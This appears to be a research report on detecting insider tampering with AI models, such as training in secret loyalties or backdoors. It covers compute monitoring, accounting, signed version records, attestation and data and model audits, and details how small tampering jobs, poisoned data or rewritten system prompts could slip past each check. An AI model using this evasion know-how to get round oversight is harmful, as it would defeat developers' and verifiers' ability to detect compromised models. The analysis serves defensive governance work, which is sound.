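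The hypothetical company from the last section used 5% of its 10,000 chips for small experiments and ran more than 170 experiments a day. If all of them involved training, a perfect monitor would detect every one, and one might be an attempt to make a model loyal to the chief executive. That run's power draw would not obviously differ from the others', because two runs on the same model with the same settings and equally long examples perform essentially the same operations in the same order, whatever the examples train the model to do.

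The energy a chip uses depends slightly on the numbers it multiplies, so the two traces would not be identical. But none of these studies tried to infer what a model was learning from the run's power draw. A sensor precise enough to reveal that might also expose the trade secrets that make companies reluctant to accept inspections. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks and to reconstruct users' text.

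Hardware signals do not prove that a model changed. Kimpson's monitor flagged every window of a run that performed every training step but discarded each update. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a similar run at a data-centre meter, all three classifiers they tried labelled it as training at least 97% of the time. A verifier would need the company's records to find out what happened.

Monitoring can help show that those records are complete. If a verifier compared the company's automatic log of training jobs with the times when the sensors detected training, they could spot any job without an entry. Someone who wanted to tamper with a model undetected would then have to get the job into the log.

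This would be a real obstacle for a rogue engineer. It would hinder an executive much less if they could have the job entered as routine fine-tuning, and it would not hinder an insider who poisoned a planned run. Catching the executive or the insider would require checking the data or the resulting model.

Narrower declarations might make false entries harder. In one of Kimpson's tests, full fine-tuning made up 7% of the recordings that defined normal work. The monitor accepted all of a later full fine-tuning run but flagged all of the LoRA training. A company could perhaps declare that a server would do only one kind of fine-tuning, and a verifier could check that. But the evidence so far comes from one chip and a very small model, and much legitimate work uses LoRA.

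Baker and colleagues propose network taps that would record random samples of the data going into and out of the chips. The verifier would compare these samples with the operator's declarations to check that the cluster had run only the declared code. This could distinguish one training program from another, which power readings may not be able to do. However, Baker and colleagues expect tapping individual chips to be very difficult. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would reveal less, and an eight-chip job might send very little data outside its own server. A tampering run could also use exactly the declared code with different training examples.

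### Chips that should not be training

Monitoring is most useful on chips where any training would break the rules, because the verifier does not have to decide whether a training job is legitimate. For example, a company might declare that it uses certain clusters only to answer users' questions.

Limiting some chips to inference could greatly reduce the number of places where someone could hide a tampering run. If sensors confirmed that 80,000 of a company's 100,000 chips did only inference, auditors could concentrate on the training done on the other 20,000. The company could no longer use its inference chips for research when demand was low, so it might accept the limit more readily for some clusters than for its whole fleet.

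Idle chips are even easier to check. Vercellino and colleagues measured an average of 72.5 watts for an idle H100, which can draw up to 700 watts when busy. A cheap meter on each server could show that supposedly spare chips were working, without classifying the work. Spare chips are an obvious choice for an unauthorised job, so this check may be more useful against tampering than a sophisticated classifier for the whole building.

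A company worried about its own staff could start by having its security team use the chips' existing readings to look for unlogged training. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud customer, who controls only the software they run, from an operator, who controls the whole machine. An ordinary engineer at an AI company is in much the same position as the customer, and would have trouble forging the readings without administrator access.

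An executive is closer to the operator, and may be able to have the readings changed or the alarms ignored. To guard against this, someone outside the company would need to own the sensors, receive the alarms, and know where all the company's chips were.

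## How much computing capacity goes unaccounted for

Sensors can reveal a small training job only on monitored chips, so someone who wants to run one undetected can look for unmonitored chips, which may be easy to find. If a verifier could explain 95% of the work done on a company's 100,000 GPUs, the remaining 5% would still be enough for about 74 tampering jobs an hour. If the company listed a tampering job as research, that job would count as part of the explained 95%.

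### Four places a small job could run

The example job takes 68 GPU-hours, the earlier estimate for training a narrow loyalty into a model with 200 billion active weights. Someone inside an AI company could run it as part of the company's declared research, on chips that are idle or reserved for answering users, on another provider's cloud, or on undeclared hardware.

Who could notice a small post-training run depends on where it takes place. Cloud providers can record the hardware a customer's job uses, its running time, its energy use and the amount of data going in and out, according to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026). Providers do not collect the customer's code or training data, because that would violate privacy.

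| Where the job runs | The AI company's own staff | The compute provider | An outside verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared research budget | Can see the job, and its data if they have access and a reason to look | Sees a customer using chips it pays for | Sees a declared research job |
| Idle or inference chips | Can notice work that nobody scheduled | Sees unusual activity or power use | Can notice training if sensors cover those chips |
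| Another provider's cloud | Might notice weights leaving, or a strange bill | Knows the customer, the hours and the data volumes | Sees nothing unless the provider reports it |
| Undeclared hardware | Might notice weights leaving | There may be no provider | Has to find the chips first |

The provider may also be a competitor. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which has an AI lab of its own, now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Customers who rent from a competitor have good reason to show it as little as possible.

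Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the route inspectors are least likely to notice. Monitoring three of the four routes very well is therefore not much use if the fourth is easy to exploit.

### How little of the budget goes on final training runs

The final run that produces a named model accounts for a small part of what an AI company spends on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, the last two being Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The rest went to things such as experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released.

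These estimates are rough. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the figure would fall to about 12%. Denain and Wu also measured spending, not operations. Failed jobs, debugging and waits between experiments leave research chips idle more often than chips in a final run, so research may account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. That idle time also makes the accounts harder to check, because the company has paid for chip-hours that produced little or no recorded work.

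OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $500 million on final runs. At the $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the tampering job would cost between $100 and $200, less than one part in 20 million of the $4.5 billion spent outside final runs. Even at Z.ai, which spent $216 million in a year, the job would cost about one part in 900,000 of the spending outside final runs.

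Research is only part of what these companies spend. Drawing on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. The compute needed for a tampering job grows only with the size of the model, so if the verifier's percentage error stays the same as budgets grow, more such jobs will probably fit within that error.

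An accountant would not notice a $200 training job, but colleagues might. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers build tools to detect AI agents misusing the company's compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. It also suggests compute limits on experiments. The same tools could catch human insiders. However, the recommendation is about egregious misuse and large amounts of compute, and a run of 68 GPU-hours is too small to count as either.

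### What compute accounting can confirm

Baker and colleagues divide a verifier's work into checking that declared uses of compute are reported accurately and follow the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses, on either known or hidden clusters. Compute accounting deals with undeclared uses of known clusters. For hidden clusters, they propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to the scrapheap, perhaps with an exemption for people who own only a few.

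Their methods are meant for large-scale use, such as 5,000 chips running for three months. That is about 11 million GPU-hours, or 160,000 times as much as the tampering job used. They add that an even higher threshold, of hundreds of thousands of chips, may be practical.

The simplest version of their accounting method begins with the number of hours for which the chips were active, which electricity meters can show. The verifier then calculates how many of those hours the declared work should have taken:

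explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a job achieves. It ranges from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software, so the verifier has to estimate it.

A small error in that estimate can hide many tampering jobs. Suppose a company declares a run of 10^24 operations on H100s, which have a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second. A verifier who assumes 40% utilisation would expect the run to take about 694,000 GPU-hours. If the company actually achieved 44%, the run took only 631,000. The verifier would then attribute 63,000 GPU-hours too many to the declared run, enough for more than 900 tampering jobs.

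If the verifier assumes, to be safe, that the company's software is as efficient as anyone's, an honest company with less efficient software can't account for all of its computing hours and looks guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best efficiency that companies achieve in practice, and helping honest companies reach it.

They also describe two alternatives. The verifier could estimate the total number of operations from measurements such as power draw, although Kimpson and colleagues found that power gives only a loose limit on that total. It could instead match each chip's physical pattern to a declared job, but this would face the difficulties of using sensors in a busy data centre.

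Throughput also varies with conditions in the building. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day during Llama 3 training. On 100,000 GPUs, a 1% variation is 1,000 GPU-hours every hour, enough for about 15 tampering jobs.

### The remaining 5%

Now suppose that accounting works well and the verifier confirms 95% of what 100,000 GPUs did. The unexplained 5% is 5,000 GPU-hours every hour, and

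5,000 ÷ 68 ≈ 74 tampering jobs an hour,

or nearly 1,800 a day.

How the 5% is distributed matters a lot. If the verifier only checks the total for the whole fleet, 5,000 chips could spend all their time on unexplained work. If every eight-chip server had to account for 95% of its own time, each would have only 0.4 unexplained GPU-hours per hour, so the tampering job would take one server a week instead of a night.

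Accounting for each server separately therefore looks much more promising than trying to make the total more accurate, but it is also much more work. Baker and colleagues note that measuring individual chips precisely may require an extra component between each chip and its power supply.

Even this would not stop the smallest jobs. Lamerton and Roger's simple backdoor first worked every time after training on 896 examples. Training the model with 200 billion active weights on that many examples would take about 45 minutes on one chip, or under six minutes on eight. A single server's 5% allowance would add up to that much computing in two hours.

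### Proposals to tighten the accounts

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer considers how governments could prevent training on chips meant only for inference. Clymer thinks any one of three measures would probably make secret training impractical with current algorithms: accounting for more than 95% of the computation, wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, or re-running outputs so accurately that under 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data.

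The 95% figure comes from an assumption about secret data centres. Clymer supposes that a developer might hide about 5% of its compute in them anyway, so hiding another 5% on monitored chips would not help it much. This is sensible if the developer wants to train a frontier model. But accounting for 95% of compute provides no protection against a job that takes minutes, because the remaining 5% of a large fleet is thousands of times more than the job needs.

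Memory wipes are more relevant to tampering. The verifier would have the servers fill their memory with random data, check that the data was there, and then let the company reload an approved model. This would erase any altered copy in memory. But if someone had tampered with the model before it was approved, each reload would restore the tampered version. A six-minute job could also finish between wipes, and the altered weights would survive if someone copied them off the server before the next wipe.

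Wiping memory every few minutes may not be feasible. Clymer says wipes may be impractical because they would have to erase more than 99.99% of a rack's memory. Cankaya estimates in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that wiping the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their solid-state drives would take hours. Wiping research clusters is also a problem because researchers need to keep their work.

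Re-running outputs tests whether a server is using the declared model. If someone secretly deployed an altered model, its outputs might not match. But Clymer says current prototypes leave about 1% of traffic unexplained, and a backdoored model may behave almost exactly like the original until its input contains the trigger. The check also cannot detect a training job whose results never appear in the server's traffic.

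Cankaya's own proposal, a 2026 reference design from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, would keep a permanent record of activity. It works roughly as follows:

1. Devices on the network links record everything that enters or leaves a group of perhaps a few hundred chips.
2. They send the verifier a hash of the traffic, which is a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data. The company keeps the data itself.
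3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the company has to produce the data that matches them.
4. Computers in a sealed environment, some trusted by the company and some by the verifier, re-run the work and check that it was what the company declared.

The company can't rewrite its history afterwards, because altered data would no longer match the hash. The design is unfinished, and Cankaya leaves most of its resource accounting to a later version. It is meant to ensure that any evasion is either very likely to be caught or "too small to be consequential". Cankaya asks readers what scale of evasion would matter. An evasion of 68 GPU-hours might well matter if it were used to tamper with a widely used model.

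The design relies on random sampling. If a fraction *p* of the work breaks the rules and the verifier checks *n* samples, the probability of finding at least one violation is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 3,000 checks find no violations, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the work broke the rules. But the tampering job would be 0.0028% of a day's work on 100,000 GPUs. If the verifier sampled in proportion to chip time and recognised the job whenever a sample hit it, 3,000 checks would find it about 8% of the time. The verifier would need about 106,000 checks that day for a 95% chance of finding it. For the 45-minute backdoor, 3,000 checks would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of success.

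Cankaya argues that sampling works well against a cheat who needs to stay hidden, because a single failure exposes them. The argument is strong for a secret programme that has to evade detection every day for months, but someone who tampers with a model may need to evade it only once. However, if the attacker needed a hundred full-size trial runs, 3,000 checks a day would almost certainly catch them.

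The record may be more valuable after someone becomes suspicious. If an engineer reported a strange job on a particular night, the verifier could demand the data for those hours instead of relying on luck. The devices would record little of what happened inside a single server, but they would probably capture the model and training data going in and the altered weights coming out.

### Looking for a large run in pieces

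Developers could also divide a large training run into smaller jobs to stay below a threshold, much as money launderers split up large deposits. To detect this, Seferis and Fist propose that cloud providers check any job the customer hasn't declared to be training against limits on total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between servers. A job that reached any of these limits would count as possible training.

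The provider would then add up the compute used by a customer's possible training jobs if they ran one after another, or if they exchanged a lot of data while running at the same time. If the total reached the legal threshold, an inspector would examine the jobs more closely. Providers would also share information about large jobs, so a customer couldn't avoid inspection by using several clouds.

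For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for a single job. The tampering job uses about 10^20. On a single eight-chip server, it would also run at less than a hundredth of the limit on operations per second and would need no fast link to another server. The provider would therefore class it as non-training and leave it out of the total.

Lower limits would not fix this. A large run split into pieces can be detected because the pieces pass along partly trained weights or exchange updates, and because together they use an enormous amount of compute. A tampering job is a single small run with no other pieces to connect it to. Seferis and Fist can also accept many false alarms because so few companies can afford frontier training, but a limit of 10^20 operations would flag almost everyone who fine-tunes a model.

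*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether developers could avoid large clusters by spreading a run across many small sites. The agreement proposed by MIRI's team would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. In Rahman's simulations, sites below that limit could together exceed 10^24 FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware, 10^25 with $31 million and 10^26 with $3.8 billion. The larger figures are quite uncertain because the largest real run of this type that Rahman cites used only 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

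Rahman focuses on pretraining because it is the hardest stage to distribute, and notes that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are easier. But someone who wants to tamper with a model doesn't need to distribute anything. Eight H100s are only half the registration limit and would cost about $200,000 at Rahman's prices, not including the rest of the server.

Rahman considers chip tracking, encouraging whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work among the most effective countermeasures. They should work well against an operation that runs for months at many sites, since it has to buy many chips and involve many people. A single server that runs for nine hours gives investigators much less to find. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would be reliable for small-scale uses of frontier models, because these require so few people.

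A chip registry would also have to be almost perfect. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. If a registry lost track of one in 100,000 of them, about 40 chips would be missing, enough to fill five eight-chip servers. By comparison, Clymer reports that intelligence agencies' estimates of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads have had a median error of about 15%.

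One of Rahman's recommendations, setting registration limits by memory as well as speed, does suit small jobs, because even a very short job needs enough memory to hold the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 200 billion weights takes up 400 gigabytes, and a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes. A registration limit of 300 gigabytes would cover that server. It would also cover many university servers, and would miss some smaller servers that could hold a compressed copy of the model.

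### Watching the weights instead of the chips

Outside chips are less of a concern when a model is closed. The developer keeps the weights private, so anyone who wants to tamper with them on outside chips has to get them out of the company and bring the altered ones back. A company may have hundreds of thousands of chips to watch, but there should be far fewer routes for taking the weights out.

Weights are also large, which makes them slow to copy out. Clymer estimates that a server rack needs a connection of only about 100 kilobytes a second to serve today's text-based models. At that speed, copying out 400 gigabytes of weights would take 46 days. Cankaya thinks defenders could limit hidden channels, such as radio signals or signals in power lines, to less than a kilobit a second. Even at a full kilobit a second, the same copy would take about a century.

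The return transfer is harder to limit by size because LoRA's added weights are under 1% of the original. They would take up at most 4 gigabytes and could arrive in 11 hours at Clymer's speed. But the transfer might be easier to notice, because companies regularly send finished models to the clusters that serve customers and seldom need those clusters to send weights back.

Developers already have a strong reason to watch for weights leaving, because they want to prevent theft. Clymer and colleagues recommend security that can stop insiders, outside attackers and AI systems, and expect this to take years of work. But security against theft mainly involves monitoring outgoing weights. To catch tampering, a company would also need to check which weights come in and whether they match an approved version.

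Monitoring model weights as they enter or leave the company won't detect a tampering job run on its own research or inference chips, because the weights never leave. It also won't detect an insider poisoning the data for a planned run. If someone has already stolen a copy of the model, monitoring can only detect the tampered copy being brought back in, although the stolen copy will go out of date when the company next updates the model.

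Some insiders also move weights as part of their job. An engineer who deploys models might copy them to several clouds every week over fast connections the company has approved. One more copy would not look unusual, and limits on slower connections would not affect it. The company could still notice a destination that serves no customers, or weights coming back from a site meant only to run the model. Companies that train models in several locations do bring weights back, so they would have to match every arrival with a declared training run. This would be a reasonable safeguard against the engineer if someone else kept the records.

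An executive might be able to approve a new destination, such as a contractor that tests models, and the transfer would then appear legitimate in the records. If an outside verifier held hashes of everything that crossed the company's boundary, as in Cankaya's design for groups of chips, the executive could not change the record later. An investigator could ask to see exactly what the contractor sent back, but only after someone suspected the contractor.

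However, an executive would have little reason to send the weights to a contractor. If they can have the job listed as research, it can run on the company's own chips. The weights would then move only from the company's storage to one of its research servers, as they do whenever a researcher fine-tunes the model.

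## Whether checks on data, weights and releases catch what compute monitoring misses

Sensors and compute accounts are unlikely to catch an executive who can list a tampering job as research. Other checks examine a model's training data, the weights that training produced, and the weights the company deploys. These checks could make it hard to swap a model or invent a training history. They are much weaker against bad examples in an approved dataset, and most depend on someone the company's leadership can't overrule.

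### Tampering that adds no training run

If an insider alters the data for an approved job, the job still runs on the planned chips for the planned time. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than text from the public internet, because companies expect attacks from outsiders and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. In 2025 an outsider, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, carried out a crude version of this attack by planting text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

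Someone can also change how a deployed model behaves without training it, by rewriting its system prompt. This happened three times in 2025 to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X.

In February 2025, Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking anyone, believing it would help. Users found the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt.

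On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes, according to the xAI statement that VentureBeat published.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI traced the posts to a software update that had brought back old instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). NDTV reported that xAI also said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

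Much less is known about intent. Only Babuschkin has given an account of the February employee's motive. For May, xAI published neither a name nor a motive, and Gizmodo noted that the company's statement strongly suggested an insider without plainly saying so. Grok's replies to users attributed the incident to a rogue employee, but a chatbot's output isn't evidence about its maker's internal affairs. xAI described the July case as an accident. Nobody has shown that any of the three was an attempt to create a secret loyalty, although the February instruction favoured two people.

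Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions are another reason to be cautious about inferring a developer's intent from a model's behaviour. xAI had not officially instructed the model to do this, according to The Decoder (2025), and the company said it was working on a fix to the model itself.

These changes were blunt enough for users to notice. A subtler instruction might have lasted for months, and a complete list of xAI's training runs would not have revealed it, because no training run was involved.

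### Tracing a model back through its versions

A model swap is easier to catch than a poisoned dataset because it leaves the company serving a file that its approved training did not produce. Against swaps, Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints and a check on the model's origin at each stage of development. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. The system could work like this:

1. When a training job ends, software computes a hash of the new weights. Changing one weight out of 200 billion gives a completely different hash.
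2. The software adds an entry to a version record. The entry contains the new hash, the hash of the parent model that the job started from, hashes of the training data and code, and the job's number.
3. An authorised person signs the entry with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.
4. Each entry also contains a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the link to every later one.
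5. Before a release, a second person follows the chain of parents back to the original pretraining run and approves one hash. The servers refuse to load weights with any other hash.

If an attacker then replaces the approved file, the hashes differ and the servers reject the replacement. To get the poisoned model accepted, the attacker would need a signed entry for it that lists a parent model, a dataset and a training job that could plausibly have produced it. An engineer who can copy files but can't sign entries or approve releases couldn't do this.

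A LoRA adapter (a small set of weights added to a model) needs its own entry, because a company can serve it alongside the unchanged original model. If the servers checked only the main file, they would miss a change made entirely in the adapter.

Banerjee and Aarne would ideally like a much fuller record, with a snapshot at every training step that might include the weights, the batch of data and the random seeds. They expect this to create major storage problems. At 400 gigabytes a snapshot, a run of 10,000 steps on a model with 200 billion weights would fill 4 petabytes. But a LoRA run needs to save only the added weights at each step, which would come to at most 40 terabytes over the whole run. So the fuller record may be practical for short post-training runs, which compute monitoring struggles with, well before it is for pretraining.

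### Checking which weights are in service

A company could approve one model and serve another. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally run their regular check of the served weights through a channel that the hardware enforces. With attestation, an outsider could do this without trusting the server's operator:

1. The verifier sends the server a new random number.
2. Protected hardware computes a hash of the software and weights that the server has loaded.
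3. The hardware signs that hash together with the random number, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old answer.
4. The verifier checks the signature and looks up the hash in the version record.

Testing a server would show only what it was running at that moment. If the verifier tested only a few servers, an operator could send selected customers to the untested ones. Attaching a signed statement of what the server was running to every answer would prevent this, but every server would need trustworthy hardware.

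The hash also has to cover more than the weights. In all three Grok incidents, xAI blamed the instructions given to the model, so a check on Grok's weights alone would probably have found nothing wrong. Banerjee and Aarne mention swapped system prompts as a related worry. An attestation could include the prompt, but prompts change often and other software may add text to them, as happened in July. The attestation would then have to cover that software too, and somebody would have to approve every change to it.

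Attestation cannot show that the approved model is safe. If someone tampered with the model before approval, the hashes match perfectly.

### Verifying a declared run

An attacker with a signing key could write a false entry claiming that a poisoned model came from an ordinary dataset. A verifier can test that claim by repeating part of the training. The developer first commits to the data, its order, the code and a series of checkpoints by handing over their hashes. The verifier then picks a stretch of the run, trains on the declared data from the checkpoint at its start, and sees whether the result matches the checkpoint at its end.

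The verifier can repeat only a sample of a long training run, and a random sample could easily miss the one stretch in which an attacker replaced the weights. The verifier would do better to start with the stretches where the weights changed more than usual.

A verifier can repeat short runs in full instead of sampling parts of them. Repeating the 68 GPU-hour job from the earlier examples would cost between $100 and $200. If 50 runs of that size contributed to a released model, repeating them all would cost about $10,000 at most. A tampering job small enough to escape compute monitoring is therefore cheap to check once somebody has listed it. For a large reinforcement-learning run that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, however, repeating just 1% would take about 14,000 GPU-hours.

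The repeated run may not match the original exactly even when the company is honest. Computers round decimal numbers, so the total can change slightly with the order in which they are added, and large clusters don't always keep the same order. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play, and they call for research on training that gives identical results every time. Until then, verifiers would have to tolerate small differences. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat, because one different word early in an attempt can change everything the model writes afterwards. Saving the attempts and repeating only the scoring and the weight updates would avoid much of this problem.

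A cryptographic proof could replace repeating the training run. The developer would produce a short proof that the committed code, applied to the committed parent model and data, gives the committed weights. The verifier could check it quickly without seeing the code, the data or either set of weights, which would suit companies worried about trade secrets. But producing such a proof takes many times more computation than the training. At a thousandfold overhead, the 68 GPU-hour job would need 68,000 GPU-hours, or about four weeks on 100 chips.

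Either method shows that the stated data and code produced these weights, but not whether the data was benign. If an insider slips bad examples into an approved dataset before the company records its hash, the training run will pass with an exact match, so someone still has to examine the data and the resulting model.

### Searching the training data

Lamerton and Roger tested how well an AI monitor could pick out the training examples that had made their models loyal to a politician. They mixed those examples with ordinary user conversations in three proportions and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then rated how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5.

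| Share of poisoned data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned. Lamerton and Roger regard data monitoring as a primary line of defence because even one flagged example can be enough to start an investigation. Their view is reasonable for these mixtures, although each percentage is based on three to seven flagged conversations.

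Detection is harder when poisoned examples are rare. The monitor wrongly gave its top rating to about 2% of ordinary conversations, or two in each sample. If the samples contained the expected number of poisoned examples, it caught roughly 40% of those. At the same rates, a dataset of a million conversations with 250 poisoned ones would produce about 100 correct flags and 20,000 false ones. A company could have a stronger model re-examine all the flagged conversations, and the company's curated data might trigger fewer false flags than real users' conversations did. But the monitor would have to read the whole dataset, because a random sample of 100 conversations would almost certainly contain no poisoned ones.

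To show how accurate a pretraining filter would have to be, Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. If 250 documents are enough to create a backdoor, an attacker would need to plant 250,000 to get that many past the filter, but these would still be only 0.00029% of the data. A filter that accurate would be a serious obstacle in post-training, because an attacker can't hide 250,000 bad examples in a dataset of 100,000.

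Filtering training data works only if the filter can recognise the bad examples. Banerjee and Aarne describe research in which an AI judge failed to filter out poisoned examples even after being told exactly how the attack worked. In other work, models acquired a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in the training data. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from innocuous-looking text written by another model that has it. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting any of these from the data.

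Subliminal learning works only when the model that wrote the training data and the model trained on it share the same base model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want companies to note in the version record which model wrote each piece of synthetic data. An auditor who found one compromised model could then trace the others that had learned from its output, even if the text looked harmless.

### Auditing the finished model

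Questioning the finished model worked badly in Lamerton and Roger's tests. They tried five techniques, including asking the model directly about its loyalties and starting an answer for it to complete, and collected 30 responses per technique from each model.

Auditors who did not know which politician the model served never detected the loyalty, even when they knew what kind of conversation triggered it. This included 1,350 responses across the three main models. When auditors knew the politician, the highest detection rate for those models was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model direct questions, and most rates were 10% or less. For the models trained on diluted data, no technique had a detection rate above 3.3%.

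These percentages are per response, and an auditor can ask many questions. If each response has a 10% chance of revealing the loyalty, 30 independent attempts have a 96% chance of revealing it at least once. An auditor who suspects the right person therefore has a much better chance of eliciting the loyalty than the low rates suggest, but would still have to recognise the revealing answer. Lamerton and Roger checked every hit by hand and, unlike a real auditor, knew what they had trained the models to do.

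They suggest testing candidate principals and triggering conditions one pair at a time. With 200 principals, 50 conditions and 20 audits per pair, that would take 200,000 audits, and they consider an exhaustive search impractical. An auditor worried about a company's leadership could start with a much shorter list, since only a few people run the company. A loyalty to a foreign government or an unknown employee's favourite cause would be harder to guess.

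Auditors do better when they can see the training data as well as the model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent the fine-tuning dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model. The agent could read examples, query both models, run tests and write code before scoring the job's risk from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits on each of eight harmful fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones. In every harmful job, the individual examples looked harmless enough to pass ordinary content filters.

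With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a 1% false-positive rate. It detected 23.1% with the data alone and only 1.4% by questioning the models alone. The data helped because the agent could use it to decide what to try. For example, after reading training examples written in a cipher, the agent worked out the cipher and used it to ask both models for something dangerous. The fine-tuned model complied, while the original gave a confused reply.

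Combining audits also improved detection. An agent that could only read the data and question the models detected 5.6% of the harmful jobs in a single audit, with no false positives. A second agent that reviewed ten such audits before deciding detected 49.4%. Accepting more false alarms made little difference. Even at a 5% false-positive rate, an agent with the full set of tools detected only 60.1%.

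A company with 170 training runs a day would get about two false alarms a day at a 1% false-positive rate, which is manageable. The true rate is uncertain, though, because Egler and colleagues ran only 100 audits of harmless jobs with each set of tools. A 56% chance of detection should also worry an employee who expects to be fired and perhaps prosecuted if caught.

But these results may not carry over to secret loyalties. Egler and colleagues studied outside customers who wanted a model to answer dangerous requests, and the agent had a standard set of such requests to test. No such set exists for loyalty to an unknown person. They also assumed that the original model was harmless. If someone had tampered with the original model, comparing it with the model trained from it might show no suspicious change, so auditors would have to work back through the version record to a model they trusted.

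Auditors might do better by examining a model's internal activity. Lamerton and Roger cite two studies that did this. MacDiarmid and colleagues detected backdoored "sleeper agent" models using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a running model's internal numbers. In an exercise by Marks and colleagues, direct questioning never found a model's hidden objective, but analysis of its internals could. However, the probes might fail if someone trained the model to evade them, and Lamerton and Roger did not try either method on their own loyal models.

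### Reviews before release

It makes sense to require these checks before a model reaches more people. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). The first review matters for tampering because a compromised model could help write code or training data for its successors long before its public release.

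The process focuses on containing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring their behaviour. This would help against a loyalty that shows up in tests, but it would do less against a hidden one unless the reviewers also traced which earlier models the model was built from and examined the data used in each training run.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) also proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in fields such as aviation, as a goal to work towards. A rule like this would miss a small fine-tuning job if it applied only to frontier runs. A review of the finished model could still cover such a job, because it would examine the model regardless of the size of the run.

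Minor updates and prompt changes need a review too, or an insider only has to get a change classified as minor.

### When the leadership controls the checks

Most of these measures assume that the people who hold the keys, keep the logs and conduct the reviews are honest, or at least that no one person controls all of them. A leadership that controls all of them could get round each one:

| Check | What the leadership could do | What would make it harder |
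|---|---|---|
| Signed version record | Order staff to sign a false entry, or take the keys | An outside body holds one of the keys needed for release |
| Attestation | Approve the tampered model, or exempt some servers | Outsiders choose the servers and audit the approved model |
| Re-running training | Declare the poisoned dataset openly, as ordinary data | The verifier examines the data too |
| Data and model audits | Pick lenient auditors, or limit their time and access | Auditors choose their own samples and report to someone else |
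| Release review | Replace the reviewers, or waive the review | A body independent of management can stop the release |

Giving an outside body a signing key is probably the easiest of these changes to make. If a release needed signatures from both the company and that body, the chief executive could not release a model alone. If the outside body signed whatever it received, its signature would add little more than a reliable date, but that date would still prevent the company from making up a release history later.

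Grok shows why a company's own log isn't enough. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts. In July, it quoted the instructions behind the antisemitic replies, but the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that at least one of them was missing from the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it went into service. The gap may well have been carelessness, but leaders with something to hide could leave the same gap on purpose. Attestation that covered the prompt would let an outsider detect when the published version differed from the one in use.

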